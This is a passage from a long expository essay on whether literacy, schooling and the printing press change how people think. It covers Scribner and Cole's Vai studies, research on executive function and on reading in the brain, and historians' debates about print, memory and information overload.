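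Other Vai learned to read Arabic or English. In almost every town, boys aged from about 4 to 24 met around a fire twice a day to memorize verses of the Qur'an from wooden boards. At first they understood neither the writing nor the language, and most only ever learned enough Arabic for prayers and familiar passages. Government and mission schools, most of them outside Vai country, taught English. About 30 percent of Vai men could read at least one of the three scripts. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's research group, reports that 20 percent read Vai, 16 percent Arabic and 6 percent English, with some men reading more than one.

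Unlike the villages Luria studied, Vai villages had men who had learned to read the Vai script without going to school. These men lived alongside neighbors who could not read and grew the same rice. If literacy by itself changes how people reason, they should have reasoned differently from those neighbors.

### What each kind of learning changed

Scribner and Cole (1978) report in *Literacy without Schooling* that they began by giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. They chose tasks on which schooled Liberians had outscored unschooled ones, and added the kinds of sorting and reasoning problems that other psychologists had linked to written language. Patricia Greenfield, for example, had found that Wolof children in Senegal who went to school were better at sorting things in several ways and explaining their choices. She attributed this to written language, but the children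 had done much more at school than learn to read.

Vai readers scored no better on any of these tasks than neighbors who could not read. Scores rose with years of schooling, and neither the Vai script nor Qur'anic study made up for a lack of it. The LCHC history reports that schooled people had the clearest advantage when they had to explain their answers. Sorting by category, however, was consistently associated only with living in a town, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, Spinuzzi's (2018) summary of Scribner and Cole's 1981 book.

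Scribner and Cole then tested a narrower idea, that learning to write makes people more aware of language itself. They asked people to define words, to separate a thing from its name, to reason from syllogisms and to say what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers had a consistent advantage only on grammar, and it was small. Scores on one task barely predicted scores on another, so there was no sign of a general awareness of language that writing could improve. Vai readers probably did better on grammar because men reading a letter together often discussed whether a phrase was proper Vai.

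That led Scribner and Cole to start from what people did with each script instead of from a theory of the literate mind. They observed these uses, worked out the skills involved, and designed tasks that used the same skills with different materials.

The most common use of the Vai script was writing letters. Men sent and received between one and forty a month, often by taxi, and the letters followed a set form. Writers followed the greetings with a sentence such as "This is your information", which signalled that the news was about to begin. Scribner and Cole taught people a simple race game, played with counters on a striped board, and asked them to explain it without the board, both face to face to someone who had never seen it and in a dictated letter. In both cases, Vai readers gave much more information than people who could not read. They usually began by saying what sort of game it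 was, just as letter writers announced their news before giving it. High-school students did best, followed by Vai readers, Arabic readers (who wrote fewer letters) and people who could not read.

The Vai script has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, which can change a word's meaning. Readers say the syllables aloud, trying different tones and vowel lengths, until they recognize a sentence. To test whether this practice improved listening, Scribner and Cole played recordings of Vai sentences spoken one syllable every two seconds. Vai readers repeated and understood them better than Arabic readers and non-readers did, and the most skilled Vai readers did best. When the recordings were divided into whole words instead, Vai readers had no advantage over other literate people.

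Qur'anic students spent years learning verses in a fixed order. Scribner and Cole tested a similar skill with a list that grew by one word on each of sixteen trials, asking people to repeat it in order each time. English students came first, but Arabic readers beat both Vai readers and people who could not read. The Arabic readers did no better than the others at recalling a story, or a list of words in any order, so their memories were not better in general.

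These comparisons involve people who chose to learn and who may have been unusual to begin with. But greater general ability would not explain why Vai readers did better than Arabic readers on the tasks that resembled reading and writing letters, yet worse on the growing list, which resembled learning verses. This argument is weaker for schooling, because the high-school students came first on both the game and the growing list, and may have been unusually able or ambitious before they started.

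### Literacy as a practice

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy is a set of practices, which are things people do repeatedly for a purpose, using a particular technology and particular knowledge. To write a Vai letter, a man needs the characters and something to write on, and he must also know the conventions of letters and what his reader has already heard. Writing many letters improves these skills, which he may then use elsewhere, such as in explaining a game. People had no script in front of them during the listening task or the face-to-face explanation, so these were effects *of* literacy, which last when people aren't reading or writing, and not only effects *with* it, which occur while they are.

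Scribner and Cole's results bear on an old argument about education. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only if the two share elements. Their opponents believed that study strengthens the mind as a whole. The Vai results favor Thorndike and Woodworth, but Scribner and Cole thought the two views could make the same predictions in a society where people use writing for hundreds of purposes, because the same skills would come up so often that they would look like a general ability.

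The theory can explain broad effects by broad practice and narrow effects by narrow practice, but Scribner and Cole admitted that they could not predict how far a skill would transfer. They had, however, used their observations to predict which tasks each group would do well on, and the scores matched their predictions. Some people who could not read scored highly on every task, so the script was only one way to acquire these skills.

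### Was the Vai script a fair test?

A supporter of the literacy thesis could object that the Vai did too little with their script. Scribner and Cole themselves called Vai literacy "severely restricted". Of the men they interviewed, 78 percent had never exchanged a letter with a stranger. Some kept diaries or wrote clan histories, and one Muslim association had a written constitution, but texts stayed in private hands and few people read what others had written. Scribner and Cole found almost no writing that examined an idea or argued a case. The Vai lacked the practices that Goody and Watt thought important in Greece, such as comparing old accounts and replying to other writers.

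These results count against the idea that learning to read and write is enough to make people reason abstractly. Goody could accept all of them, because he held that the effects of writing depend on its social setting. Havelock could have objected that the Vai script was a syllabary, which he considered much inferior to an alphabet. Anyone who still holds the literacy thesis has to say which uses of writing lead to abstract reasoning and show that they do.

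Scribner and Cole did not claim to have ruled out an effect of writing on argument. They reasoned that if writing letters trains the skills of letter-writing, then writing arguments should train some of the skills of argument. Testing this would require people who wrote essays but had never been to school, and such people are hard to find.

They also separated two questions that proponents of the literacy thesis tend to conflate: whether a way of reasoning needed writing to develop, and whether later generations need writing to learn it. It may have needed writing at first even if people can later learn it by talking to a teacher. So a study of Vai farmers cannot show whether the Greeks could have developed formal logic without writing.

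### Were the tests schoolwork?

Another difficulty is that the tests on which schooled people did best looked much like schoolwork. Cole's team met this problem in the Yucatán peninsula of Mexico, where they compared Maya people who had been to school for different lengths of time. *Cross-Cultural and Historical Perspectives on the Developmental Consequences of Education* (Cole, 2005) gives the example of a word association test. Given the word "duck", adolescents who had attended high school answered with words such as "goose" and "chicken", while those who had not been to school were more likely to say "swim", "fly" or "eat". Intelligence tests give more credit for "goose". Yet the farmers knew that a duck is a kind of fowl, and said so when they talked about market prices.

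Memory tests gave similar results. Daniel Wagner showed Maya people of different ages seven picture cards, one at a time, and then asked where one of the pictures had been. Scores rose with years of schooling, not with age, because people who had been to school rehearsed the cards as they went. But when people had to remember a folk story, or where objects stood in a model of their own town, the effect of schooling disappeared.

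Cole and colleagues came to suspect that the tests were "covert models of schooling". Few people outside a classroom have to memorize a row of unrelated pictures. A fair comparison would need tasks equally familiar to both groups. These proved hard to find, though other researchers later found some in the arithmetic of market trading. Luria's syllogisms may have the same problem. Later studies found that people without schooling do much better if the experimenter sets the puzzle in an imaginary world, where nobody expects them to know the answer from experience.

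Schooling still matters. Cole was most impressed by research by Robert LeVine and colleagues on mothers in many countries, which found that the children of women who had been to elementary school were healthier and less likely to die in infancy. LeVine thought this was because the mothers had learned to follow official language and deal with institutions such as clinics. Cole notes that the women who went to school may have differed in other ways, and that the causes need more research. If LeVine is right, schooling trains skills that are very useful in societies run by people who have been to school.

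### Switching rules in Kunene

The same problem has come up with "executive function", psychologists' name for the abilities people use to control their attention and behavior. In a standard test, children sort cards by color and are then told to sort them by shape. In most published studies, three-year-olds keep sorting by color and five-year-olds switch. Psychologists have treated this as normal human development, and some countries use such tests in national assessments of young children.

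Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, gave this test and others to 76 children in Britain, 73 Tsimane children in Bolivia with limited schooling, and two groups from closely related peoples in the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. In Kunene, 70 of the children attended good schools and 64 had no schooling. Among children over ten, none of the British children failed to switch rules, compared with 1 of 41 schooled Kunene children, 6 of 31 Tsimane children, and 7 of 20 unschooled Kunene children. The researchers excluded children who failed a check that they understood the sorting, who made up no more than 10 percent of any group.

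The British children also remembered longer lists of words, although they were younger on average. Of the 76 British children, 27 could repeat more than four words in order, but only 7 of the 207 children in the other groups could. Those groups included the schooled children in Kunene, so a good school alone did not close the gap. The researchers think that living in a society organized around schooling matters too.

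Cole and the mathematician John Gay saw something similar decades earlier among unschooled Kpelle farmers in Liberia. Every farmer could sort a set of cards one way, but even with unlimited time, 35 percent did not find a second way and 84 percent did not find a third. They were capable adults whose lives gave them no reason to re-sort cards. Joseph Henrich, one of the Kunene researchers, calls executive function "a set of skills you need to navigate school and schooled worlds" in the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025).

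The published paper is more careful about causes. It compares existing groups, and the researchers say the results are consistent with an effect of schooling but do not prove one. They doubt that poor nutrition or genes could explain most of the gap. If the test measured brain development, many unschooled ten-year-olds would be behind British five-year-olds, yet ten-year-olds in Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings.

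Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalyzed the data and found that scores also rose with age among children who had never been to school, so something other than schooling must have helped them. Among schooled children, those with higher scores also tended to do better in mathematics and reading. After Niebaum allowed for years in school, 17 of the 18 links between test scores and performance in these subjects were still positive, though only six were statistically significant. The tests therefore pick up real differences between children in the same community. But mathematics and reading are school subjects, and Niebaum agrees that nobody yet knows whether the scores predict anything else in these communities.

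Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) accept in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* that executive function can be both universal and specific to a culture. They also defend using school-like tests in some cases. A Himba girl in Kunene who now herds cattle may soon go to school, and a card-sorting test may show how well she will cope with arbitrary rules there. The test is a much weaker measure of how well she manages now.

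What counts as good thinking therefore depends partly on who sets the test. Kroupin and colleagues imagine a Himba psychologist who regards herding as a basic mental skill, since it requires watching the whole herd, its weaker animals, the land and any dangers for a full day. Children in Boston do very badly on her tests. They improve when she designs a herding video game to make the test fairer, but she is still measuring a skill they have little use for. Psychologists from schooled societies have tested other peoples in this way for most of a century, and governments and international bodies have acted on their results. In 1965 the head of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, called for faster literacy programs to overcome deep psychological differences between oral and literate people. Scribner and Cole's evidence did not support designing such programs on the assumption that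 adults who cannot read are unable to think abstractly or reason logically.

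## What learning to read does to the brain

Scribner and Cole used test scores to infer how reading had changed the Vai. Neuroscientists have since looked for changes in the brain itself, but like Luria, they have to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. One way is to study adults who missed school as children and learned to read later. If they differ from neighbors who never learned, childhood schooling cannot be the reason. Researchers can also teach adults who cannot read and test them before and after.

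Earlier work had run into this difficulty. *Literacy as a determining factor for brain organization* (Parente, Fonseca and Scherer, 2008) describes a Brazilian project of the 1980s, led by André Roch Lecours, on people with damage to one side of the brain. Damage to the right side made naming things harder for illiterate patients but had no clear effect on naming in literate ones, which suggested that literacy makes language depend more on the left side. But the illiterate patients had never attended school and the literate ones had at least eight years of it, so the results could not show whether literacy or schooling mattered. A Portuguese study found no such contrast, with language problems in about 55 percent of both schooled and illiterate patients.

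### Taking the first sound off "tin"

A reader of English who is asked to say "tin" without its first sound will usually answer "in" at once. Adults who cannot read find this very hard, although they don't confuse the two words in conversation. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to add or remove a sound at the start of invented words. Illiterate adults could not do it, but people from similar backgrounds who had learned to read as adults did it fairly easily.

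These smallest units of speech are called phonemes. Speakers run them together and can hold a conversation without noticing them, but people learning an alphabet have to notice them because the letters stand for them. Learning to read seems to improve awareness specifically of the sounds that the script represents. According to *Processing of syllable stress is functionally different from phoneme processing*, alphabetic readers are better than illiterate people at removing or swapping phonemes, but learning to read doesn't similarly improve how they handle stress, which most spelling doesn't mark. Similarly, Vai readers had an advantage in piecing together speech broken into syllables, the units their script represents.

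Illiterate adults do worse on other language tasks too, such as listing words that begin with "p", but schooling could explain some of these gaps. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* cites a study that tested this by including self-taught readers and people who had been to school without becoming literate. The study found that literacy itself affected working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

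### A patch of cortex that responds to writing

In 1892 the French neurologist Jules Déjerine described a patient, Monsieur C., who lost the ability to read after damage to the underside of the brain, toward the back. Fernandes and Kolinsky (2015), in *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, note that he could still write and had no other mental difficulty. Part of this region, on the left side, is now called the visual word form area. In people who can read, it responds strongly to writing and is in nearly the same place whatever script they use.

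That is puzzling, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved a part for it. The French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that reading takes over tissue that evolved to recognize other things, an idea they called neuronal recycling. According to *Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014), this patch suits reading because it favors the center of the field of view, where people see fine detail. It also lies in a region that can recognize a shape despite changes in its appearance, and it has fairly direct connections to the language areas.

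For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), the best-known test of the idea, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. During the scans, the volunteers looked at letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. The better they read, the more strongly the word form area responded to strings of letters, and reading speed accounted for nearly half of the variation in this response between people. In readers, written sentences also activated almost all of the left-hemisphere network that handles speech.

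Nearly all of these effects appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. They read more slowly than people who had learned as children, and they used a wider set of regions on both sides of the brain, including some linked to effortful reading. Dehaene and colleagues left open whether more practice would have removed these differences.

Learning to read also changed how the brain responds to speech. A region behind the main hearing area, which helps to code speech sounds, responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in readers as in illiterate adults. When volunteers had to decide whether something they heard was a real word, the word form area became active only in those who could read. This lends some support to Ong's remark about picturing the spelling of "nevertheless", though not much, because the area did not respond this way when people merely listened to sentences.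 Readers seem to use spelling for some listening tasks but not others.

### Lessons in two villages

Dehaene and colleagues compared different people at one time, so the late learners might have been unusual before they learned to read. In *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) followed the same people over time. They recruited adults, nearly all women and about 32 years old on average, from two villages near Lucknow in northern India. A professional teacher taught one group to read and write Hindi for six months, beginning with the 46 main characters of the Devanagari script, while the other group had no lessons.

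The learners went from recognizing about 10 characters to 34, and from reading fewer than one word on the test to reading seven. The untaught group did not improve. The researchers scanned everyone at rest, before and after, and measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together. Among the learners, visual areas at the back of the brain became more closely linked with two deeper structures that help direct the eyes and attention. People whose links strengthened more also tended to gain more letters and words, though the correlations were moderate, at about 0.4.

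The study began with 51 people and ended with 30, and the untaught group shrank from 23 to 9. The researchers do not know why 18 people missed scans. The nine who stayed in the untaught group may have differed from those who left, and they are too few for a strong comparison. Because the untaught group did nothing in place of the lessons, Skeide and colleagues also could not tell whether the change came from reading or from months of practice with intricate shapes.

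German researchers have studied the reverse of the Vai case, adults who went to school for years but never learned to read well. In *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults*, Boltzmann and Rüsseler (2013) recorded an electrical brain response that appears within a fifth of a second of seeing something. In 20 adults who took an intensive literacy course, the response to words grew, but the response to strings of symbols did not. Ten similar adults who did not take the course showed no change. In *Changed functional connectivity at rest in functional illiterates after extensive literacy training*, Mohammadi, Münte and colleagues (2020) followed 20 such adults through seven months of daily lessons, which raised their reading from about a first-grade to a third-grade level. Connections within their visual network strengthened, and the changes in connectivity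 were associated with gains in reading speed and spelling.

### Do readers lose ground with faces?

If reading recycles brain tissue, whatever that tissue did before might suffer. The patch that becomes the word form area also responds to faces, so Dehaene and colleagues looked for a loss there. They found a weaker response to faces in readers than in illiterate adults of similar income and status, but the trend across all 63 volunteers fell short of statistical significance. The response was weaker only in the cortex around the spots that responded most to faces, and the difference was clearest in people who had learned to read as children. They called the competition between words and faces "modest", but raised the possibility that people's skill with faces suffers as their reading improves.

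*Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of more than ninety adults in northern India, from people who could not read to skilled readers. More literate people had stronger responses in early visual areas to images other than text, and the areas for faces, houses and tools were no smaller in readers. Patterns of activity for text and for faces were more alike in readers, as one would expect if the word form area overlaps its neighbors without displacing them. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019), Falk Huettig, one of the leaders of the study, concludes that "learning to read is good for you". The scans don't establish this, because a stronger response is not always a better one. Dehaene and colleagues took weaker responses to speech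 in some regions as a sign that readers understood it more easily.

Studies of children suggest a milder kind of recycling. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. Responses to words developed in areas that had responded weakly to pictures of tools, near the face areas but separate from them, and responses to other things stayed largely stable. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, ran a randomized trial with five-year-olds, who spent 30 hours over two weeks learning either letters or spoken-language skills. Among the children who learned letters, those whose response to words grew more also tended to show a growing response to faces, the opposite of what a trade-off between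 the two would produce.

The two-week trial was too short to produce a patch that preferred words, so it cannot rule out competition over years of schooling. Yeatman and colleagues cite a study that followed children through elementary school and found that areas responding to limbs shrank while areas responding to words grew. But a smaller area matters mainly if people become worse at recognizing something, and literate people do better on some tests of face recognition. *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* reports that literacy increases the advantage of upright faces over upside-down ones, which psychologists treat as a sign of expertise with faces.

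### Learning that b is not d

The best evidence of a cost concerns mirror images. A tiger is just as dangerous facing left as facing right, and the visual systems of people and many animals treat the two views as the same. This makes it harder to learn the Latin alphabet, in which "b" and "d" are different letters. Adults who have never learned to read are poor at telling mirrored pictures apart. In one test, they correctly called a mirrored pair different only about 65 percent of the time. People who learn to read, even as adults, become much better at this, and the skill extends from letters to shapes and objects.

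In *A cultural side effect*, Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014) showed adults two pictures in a row and asked whether both showed the same object, whichever way it faced. For graspable objects, such as a hammer, the 17 illiterate adults took 826 milliseconds on average whether the second picture was identical or mirrored. The 15 people who had learned to read as children averaged 591 milliseconds for identical pictures and 625 for mirrored ones. The 15 late learners slowed down by a similar amount, so readers apparently cannot help noticing the reversal, even when the task calls for ignoring it.

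The slowdown is real but tiny, and the readers were still faster on mirrored pictures than the illiterate adults were on any pictures. Schooling in childhood cannot explain it, since the late learners showed it too. Fernandes and Kolinsky also mention a large study of children that found no effect of reading on general visual skills, and they suggest that reading may change only the visual habits that interfere with it.

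### Old age, poverty and reasoning

These experiments tested narrow abilities. The strongest recent evidence that literacy is linked to broader ones comes from *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function* (Strangmann, Briceño and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed tests of 2,553 older people in India. None had more than four years of schooling, and 84 percent could not read. Testers replaced written items with spoken ones or gestures for those who needed it. Among people who spoke one language, those who could not read scored lower in every area. The gap was about half a standard deviation for language, 0.4 for "executive" tasks such as pattern puzzles and counting down in sevens, 0.3 for drawing and copying, and 0.2 for memory.

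Strangmann and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, years of school, parents' education, household spending and whether people lived in rural areas, but the readers had on average about two more years of schooling, and far more of them were men. The study tested people once and relied on their own reports of whether they could read. No adjustment can fully capture why one poor family kept a child at school and another did not, or whether children who learned quickly were the ones who stayed. Strangmann and colleagues also suggest that reading may help by leading to better jobs and more stimulating pastimes. In that case the benefit would come from decades of doing things that reading makes possible, much as Scribner and Cole's account of literacy as a practice would predict.

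Poverty complicates the brain studies as well. In India literacy is closely tied to social class, so the researchers near Lucknow recruited people of the same class, as Nautilus' *Learning to read in your 30s profoundly transforms the brain* explains. In the study by Dehaene and colleagues, stronger responses to faces and houses in some brain regions at first seemed to go with better reading, but they turned out to occur mainly in people who lived in towns, whether or not those people read well. Only ten of their 63 volunteers were illiterate, so a few unusual people could have shifted the averages.

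The skill claim is still well supported, because several kinds of evidence agree. Learning to read makes people more aware of phonemes, faster to respond to print and better at telling mirror images apart. These are effects *of* the tool, since they show up even when people aren't reading, such as when they listen to speech or look at pictures of objects such as hammers.

The studies give much less support to the nature claim. Awareness of phonemes comes closest to a new kind of thinking, since adults rarely seem to acquire it without an alphabet, but it is awareness of speech, not a new way of drawing conclusions. Any lasting skill has to change the brain. Boltzmann and Rüsseler point out that the electrical response they measured is also larger for birds in bird experts and for cars in car experts, but that doesn't show that bird experts reason differently from other people. The scanning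 studies did not test logic or argument. The closest task was simple arithmetic, which Dehaene and colleagues gave to their volunteers. When the instructions were spoken, illiterate and literate adults used the same brain regions to the same degree.

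## The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz in the 1450s, and by the early sixteenth century every region of Europe had presses. Chinese printers had already used carved wooden blocks for centuries, and Koreans had cast metal type, but the debate over how print affected thought has mostly concerned Europe. Nearly all the early customers could already read, so if the press changed how they thought, it did so through what they read, how much they read, and how far they could rely on it.

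Printing greatly increased the output of books. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, Eisenstein (1968) estimated that a hard-working copyist produced two books in just under a year, while an early printer usually produced between 200 and 1,000 copies of a single edition.

### Lines of identical letters

In *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), the Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan argued that print had allowed sight to dominate the other senses. People listening to a story hear a voice, watch a face and sit among other listeners, while readers of a printed book follow identical letters along straight lines, usually in silence and alone. McLuhan claimed that print had led Europeans to think in sequence and to see themselves as separate individuals, each with a single point of view. He traced nationalism, Protestantism and capitalism to the same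 habits.

McLuhan's claim about the nature of thought is a very large one. He declined to add a claim about value, and wrote that a moral complaint about print would be like cursing a buzz saw for cutting off fingers. His book consists of 107 short chapters built around quotations, many of them from Shakespeare and James Joyce. He holds that manuscript culture relied much more on hearing and touch than print culture did. But he supports this mainly with quotations, and it needs firmer evidence, because a medieval monk also followed lines of letters across a page. Silent reading is older than print too. The historian Paul Saenger, in *Space Between Words* (1997), traced its spread to scribes of the early Middle Ages who began leaving gaps between words. McLuhan thought print carried the effects of the alphabet much further than manuscripts could, but he offered no way to measure how much further.

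Elizabeth Eisenstein, an American historian, complained that McLuhan had jumbled his data and ignored their historical context. She kept a more modest version of one of his ideas, that the way a book arranges its contents guides its readers' thoughts. For example, once every copy of an edition had the same page numbers, one index could work for all of them.

### Where was Saturn?

Eisenstein's own thesis was about what scholars could do with the books they owned. Before print, a scholar who wanted to compare several accounts of a subject often had to travel to find them. A sixteenth-century scholar could buy them and see where they disagreed.

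Scholars in different cities could also consult nearly identical copies, so one of them could tell all the others which word on which page was wrong. Erasmus published lists of errata, which Saint Jerome could not do because each of his readers had a handwritten copy with its own mistakes. But printing also repeated mistakes across many copies. In 1631, printers were fined for a Bible that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery.

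Eisenstein gave most weight to what she called typographical fixity, the preservation of texts in stable form through print. Copyists introduced new mistakes each time they reproduced a text, and manuscripts rotted, burned or went missing, so scholars spent much of their effort recovering what earlier ones had known. The manuscript of Lucretius that a book-hunter found in 1417 has since disappeared, but a printer issued the poem in 1473, thirty more editions followed before 1600, and the poem has not been lost again.

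Her mechanism is easiest to follow in astronomy. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* explains that astronomers worked out tables from a theory of the heavens, then used them to compute an ephemeris, a list of where each planet would be on a given day. The thirteenth-century Alfonsine tables, printed in 1483, followed Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the center. In 1551 Erasmus Reinhold published the Prutenic tables, which followed Copernicus.

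On 1 May 1564 Tycho Brahe, a seventeen-year-old Dane, checked the positions of four planets against two printed ephemerides, one Copernican and one Ptolemaic. Each was more accurate for two of the planets. The Copernican ephemeris put Mars 1 degree 8 minutes from where he saw it, while the Ptolemaic one was off by 2 degrees 40 minutes, more than five times the width of the full Moon. For Saturn, the Ptolemaic error was only 7 minutes and the Copernican error was 2 degrees 24 minutes.

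With handwritten tables, Tycho could not have known whether an error like that came from the theory or from a copying mistake. Printed tables could still contain misprints, but every owner of the edition had the same figure and could check it. Tycho kept making comparisons until the year he died. For the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the Copernican prediction was closer in 116 of 148 cases, but for the Sun the Ptolemaic one was closer in 54 of 73. Neither system was accurate enough, and Johannes Kepler used Tycho's observations to replace the circles in both with ellipses.

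Eisenstein disputed the claim by two French historians, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, that printing had not sped up the acceptance of new theories. They pointed out that Copernicus's book had no second edition for 23 years, but she answered that by then astronomers were widely using the Prutenic tables, which were computed from it. According to Humanist's *Johns' critique of Latour*, the sociologist Bruno Latour later drew on her work to argue that modern science arose from tools that brought many records together without distortion, rather than from changes in people's minds. On that reading, print's effects came from people working *with* the tool, and we need not claim that it changed the nature of thought.

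The astronomers' work also shows the limits of this mechanism. Tycho's full observations were in handwritten notebooks, which Kepler could use because he had gone to Prague to work with Tycho. The Alfonsine tables had survived more than two centuries of hand copying well enough to be worth printing. Anthony Grafton objected more generally, in a 1980 review excerpted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, that Eisenstein played down how far texts could circulate in stable form before print.

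### Badly copied moons

The historian Adrian Johns went further in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that early printed books were reliable only when somebody worked to make them so. Curtis Whitaker's review, *Adrian Johns, The Nature of the Book*, retells several of the cases. Rogue publishers copied Galileo's diagrams of the Moon so carelessly that for the rest of the century readers could hardly find a trustworthy edition. Newton had to watch over a printer who cared more about pirated almanacs and pornography than about the *Principia*. Tycho avoided such trouble by printing on his own press and delivering the books by hand, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*. Galileo and Tycho depended on the same kind of machine, and the difference in reliability came from who controlled the copying.

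Authors who could not print their own books depended on institutions to regulate printing. In London the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who had the right to print each title and searched shops for illegal work. Government licensers decided which books could appear. *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*, on kfitz.info, reproduces a passage in which Johns describes how learned men protected their reputations. They formed bodies that licensed their own books, and they invented the learned periodical, whose rules limited what printers could do. The Royal Society did both in the 1660s.

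Eisenstein replied to Johns in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, and *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams 2004) summarizes the exchange. She accused him of treating the shift from script to print as inconsequential, and of confusing the spread of printing shops in the fifteenth century with the industrial presses of four hundred years later. Johns answered that he too considered the beginning of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history, and had meant to supplement her book. But he credited the preservation of texts to "printing put to use in particular ways", not to printing itself.

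Johns has the better case on reliability, and Eisenstein granted part of it in 1968, when she wrote that copies of an edition varied and errors abounded. She argued then that a scholar who publishes errata can do something Jerome could not, and nothing in Johns's evidence disproves this. The press made uniform texts possible, since no guild could have kept five hundred handwritten copies alike, but it took people's work to make those texts trustworthy.

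Anyone who credits print with the rise of science is also crediting guilds, censors and learned societies. *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order, 1450-1830* (Johns, 2006), a review of another historian's work, treats uniformity in print as something communities achieved over centuries. Guilds, censors and societies also decided whose printed claims deserved belief, which the press could not do. Without them, readers in a city full of books would have had little reason to believe what they read.

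### A hundred and fifty psalms

Medieval scholars had prized a trained memory. In the twelfth century Hugh of Saint Victor, a teacher in Paris, told his pupils to imagine a row of 150 numbered compartments and store the opening words of one psalm in each, then to number the verses in the same way. A pupil who did this could recite the psalms in any order or go straight to a particular verse. Hugh also advised them always to learn from the same copy, because the look of the page helped them remember the words. Mary Carruthers, who describes the method in *The Book of Memory* (1990), argues that scholars thought of a good memory as part of a good character, and that they trained their memories mainly to compose. Thomas Aquinas was said to dictate to several secretaries at once.

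Another technique, which came from ancient orators, was to imagine a building, put a striking image in each room and then mentally walk through it. Frances Yates traced its history in *The Art of Memory* (1966). The art was still in use more than a century after Gutenberg. A handbook printed in 1491 made it better known, and Giordano Bruno was publishing elaborate memory systems in the 1580s. By then it also had critics, and not only because of print. Erasmus thought that study, order and care served a student better. Some English Protestants objected to filling the mind with images. The French educator Peter Ramus taught students to remember a subject by dividing it into branches, in charts that suited the printed page. Montaigne, who complained of his bad memory, wrote that knowing something by heart is not the same as knowing it.

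Eisenstein says that the memory arts lost importance after printing arrived, and their loss of esteem is well documented. It is less clear whether people's memories became worse, as Plato's king had predicted, because nobody tested medieval or Renaissance scholars. The history of print is therefore much better evidence for a change in what teachers valued than for a change in how well people remembered.

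### Too many books

The ability to find things gained esteem. The historian Ann Blair reports in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (2003) that a typical French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century owned sixty books. A century later Montaigne had about a thousand, an exceptional number, and in the early eighteenth century Montesquieu had more than three thousand. Conrad Gesner, a Swiss scholar who tried to catalog every known book, complained in 1545 of their "confusing and harmful abundance".

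Complaints about having too many books, and tools for coping with them, are older than print. In 1255 Vincent of Beauvais explained that he had compiled an encyclopedia because books were many, time was short and memory was slippery. Alphabetical indexes date from the same century. Blair (2011) argues in *Too Much to Know* that printing brought the problem to far more people.

Readers responded by reading selectively. Francis Bacon advised that some books should only be tasted and a few chewed and digested. Gesner said that people should consult his book on animals, not read it through. One owner of Erasmus's *Adages* found its 257 topic headings in no useful order and wrote out an alphabetical index to them by hand. Printers competed for such customers by advertising a "most complete" index on the title page, even for some books that had no index.

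The commonplace book, a notebook of passages sorted under headings, stood between the old ideal and the new one. Jesuit teachers recommended it partly for memory, because copying a passage helped pupils remember it and they could then learn the collection by heart. Vincent Placcius, a professor in Hamburg, preferred to hang slips of paper on labelled hooks in a cabinet, so that he could rearrange them. Charles Sorel, historian to the French king, thought commonplace books were for schoolboys. He told scholars to make coded marks in the margins of their books instead, so that they could review in half an hour a book that had taken days to read.

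Scholars disagreed about the value of these shortcuts. Gabriel Naudé, a French librarian, urged every library to buy reference works because life was short. He also told of a respected scholar who copied a page about a difficult word from one of his fifty dictionaries and admitted to a friend that readers would think it had taken him two days. In England, Meric Casaubon blamed such aids for a decline in learning and called for a return to hard study. The Jesuit Francesco Sacchini told students to read a few good books from beginning to end. The defenders won without proving that consulting a book makes a better mind than memorizing one. Printers kept selling reference works, and even the critics assumed that their readers owned some.

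### From print to television

McLuhan expected electronic media to reverse the effects of print and bring people back together in a "global village". Ong, whose literacy thesis rested on the contrast between speech and writing, called the talk on radio and television "secondary orality", a spoken culture that depends on scripts. The American critic Neil Postman saw mainly a loss. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) he described an Illinois audience in 1854 ready to hear Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas for about seven hours, with a break for dinner, and argued that television had turned politics, news and religion into entertainment. Postman was inclined to believe that media change the structure of people's minds, but said that his argument, which was about public conversation, did not require it.

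In an early test in the 1950s, McLuhan's Toronto group gave the same lecture to matched sets of students in a studio, on television, on radio and in print, then examined them immediately. The television group did best and the readers worst. When the researchers repeated the test with the material adapted to each medium, radio beat television. The ranking therefore depended on how the material was presented, and an immediate examination cannot show whether a medium changes how people think when they are away from it.

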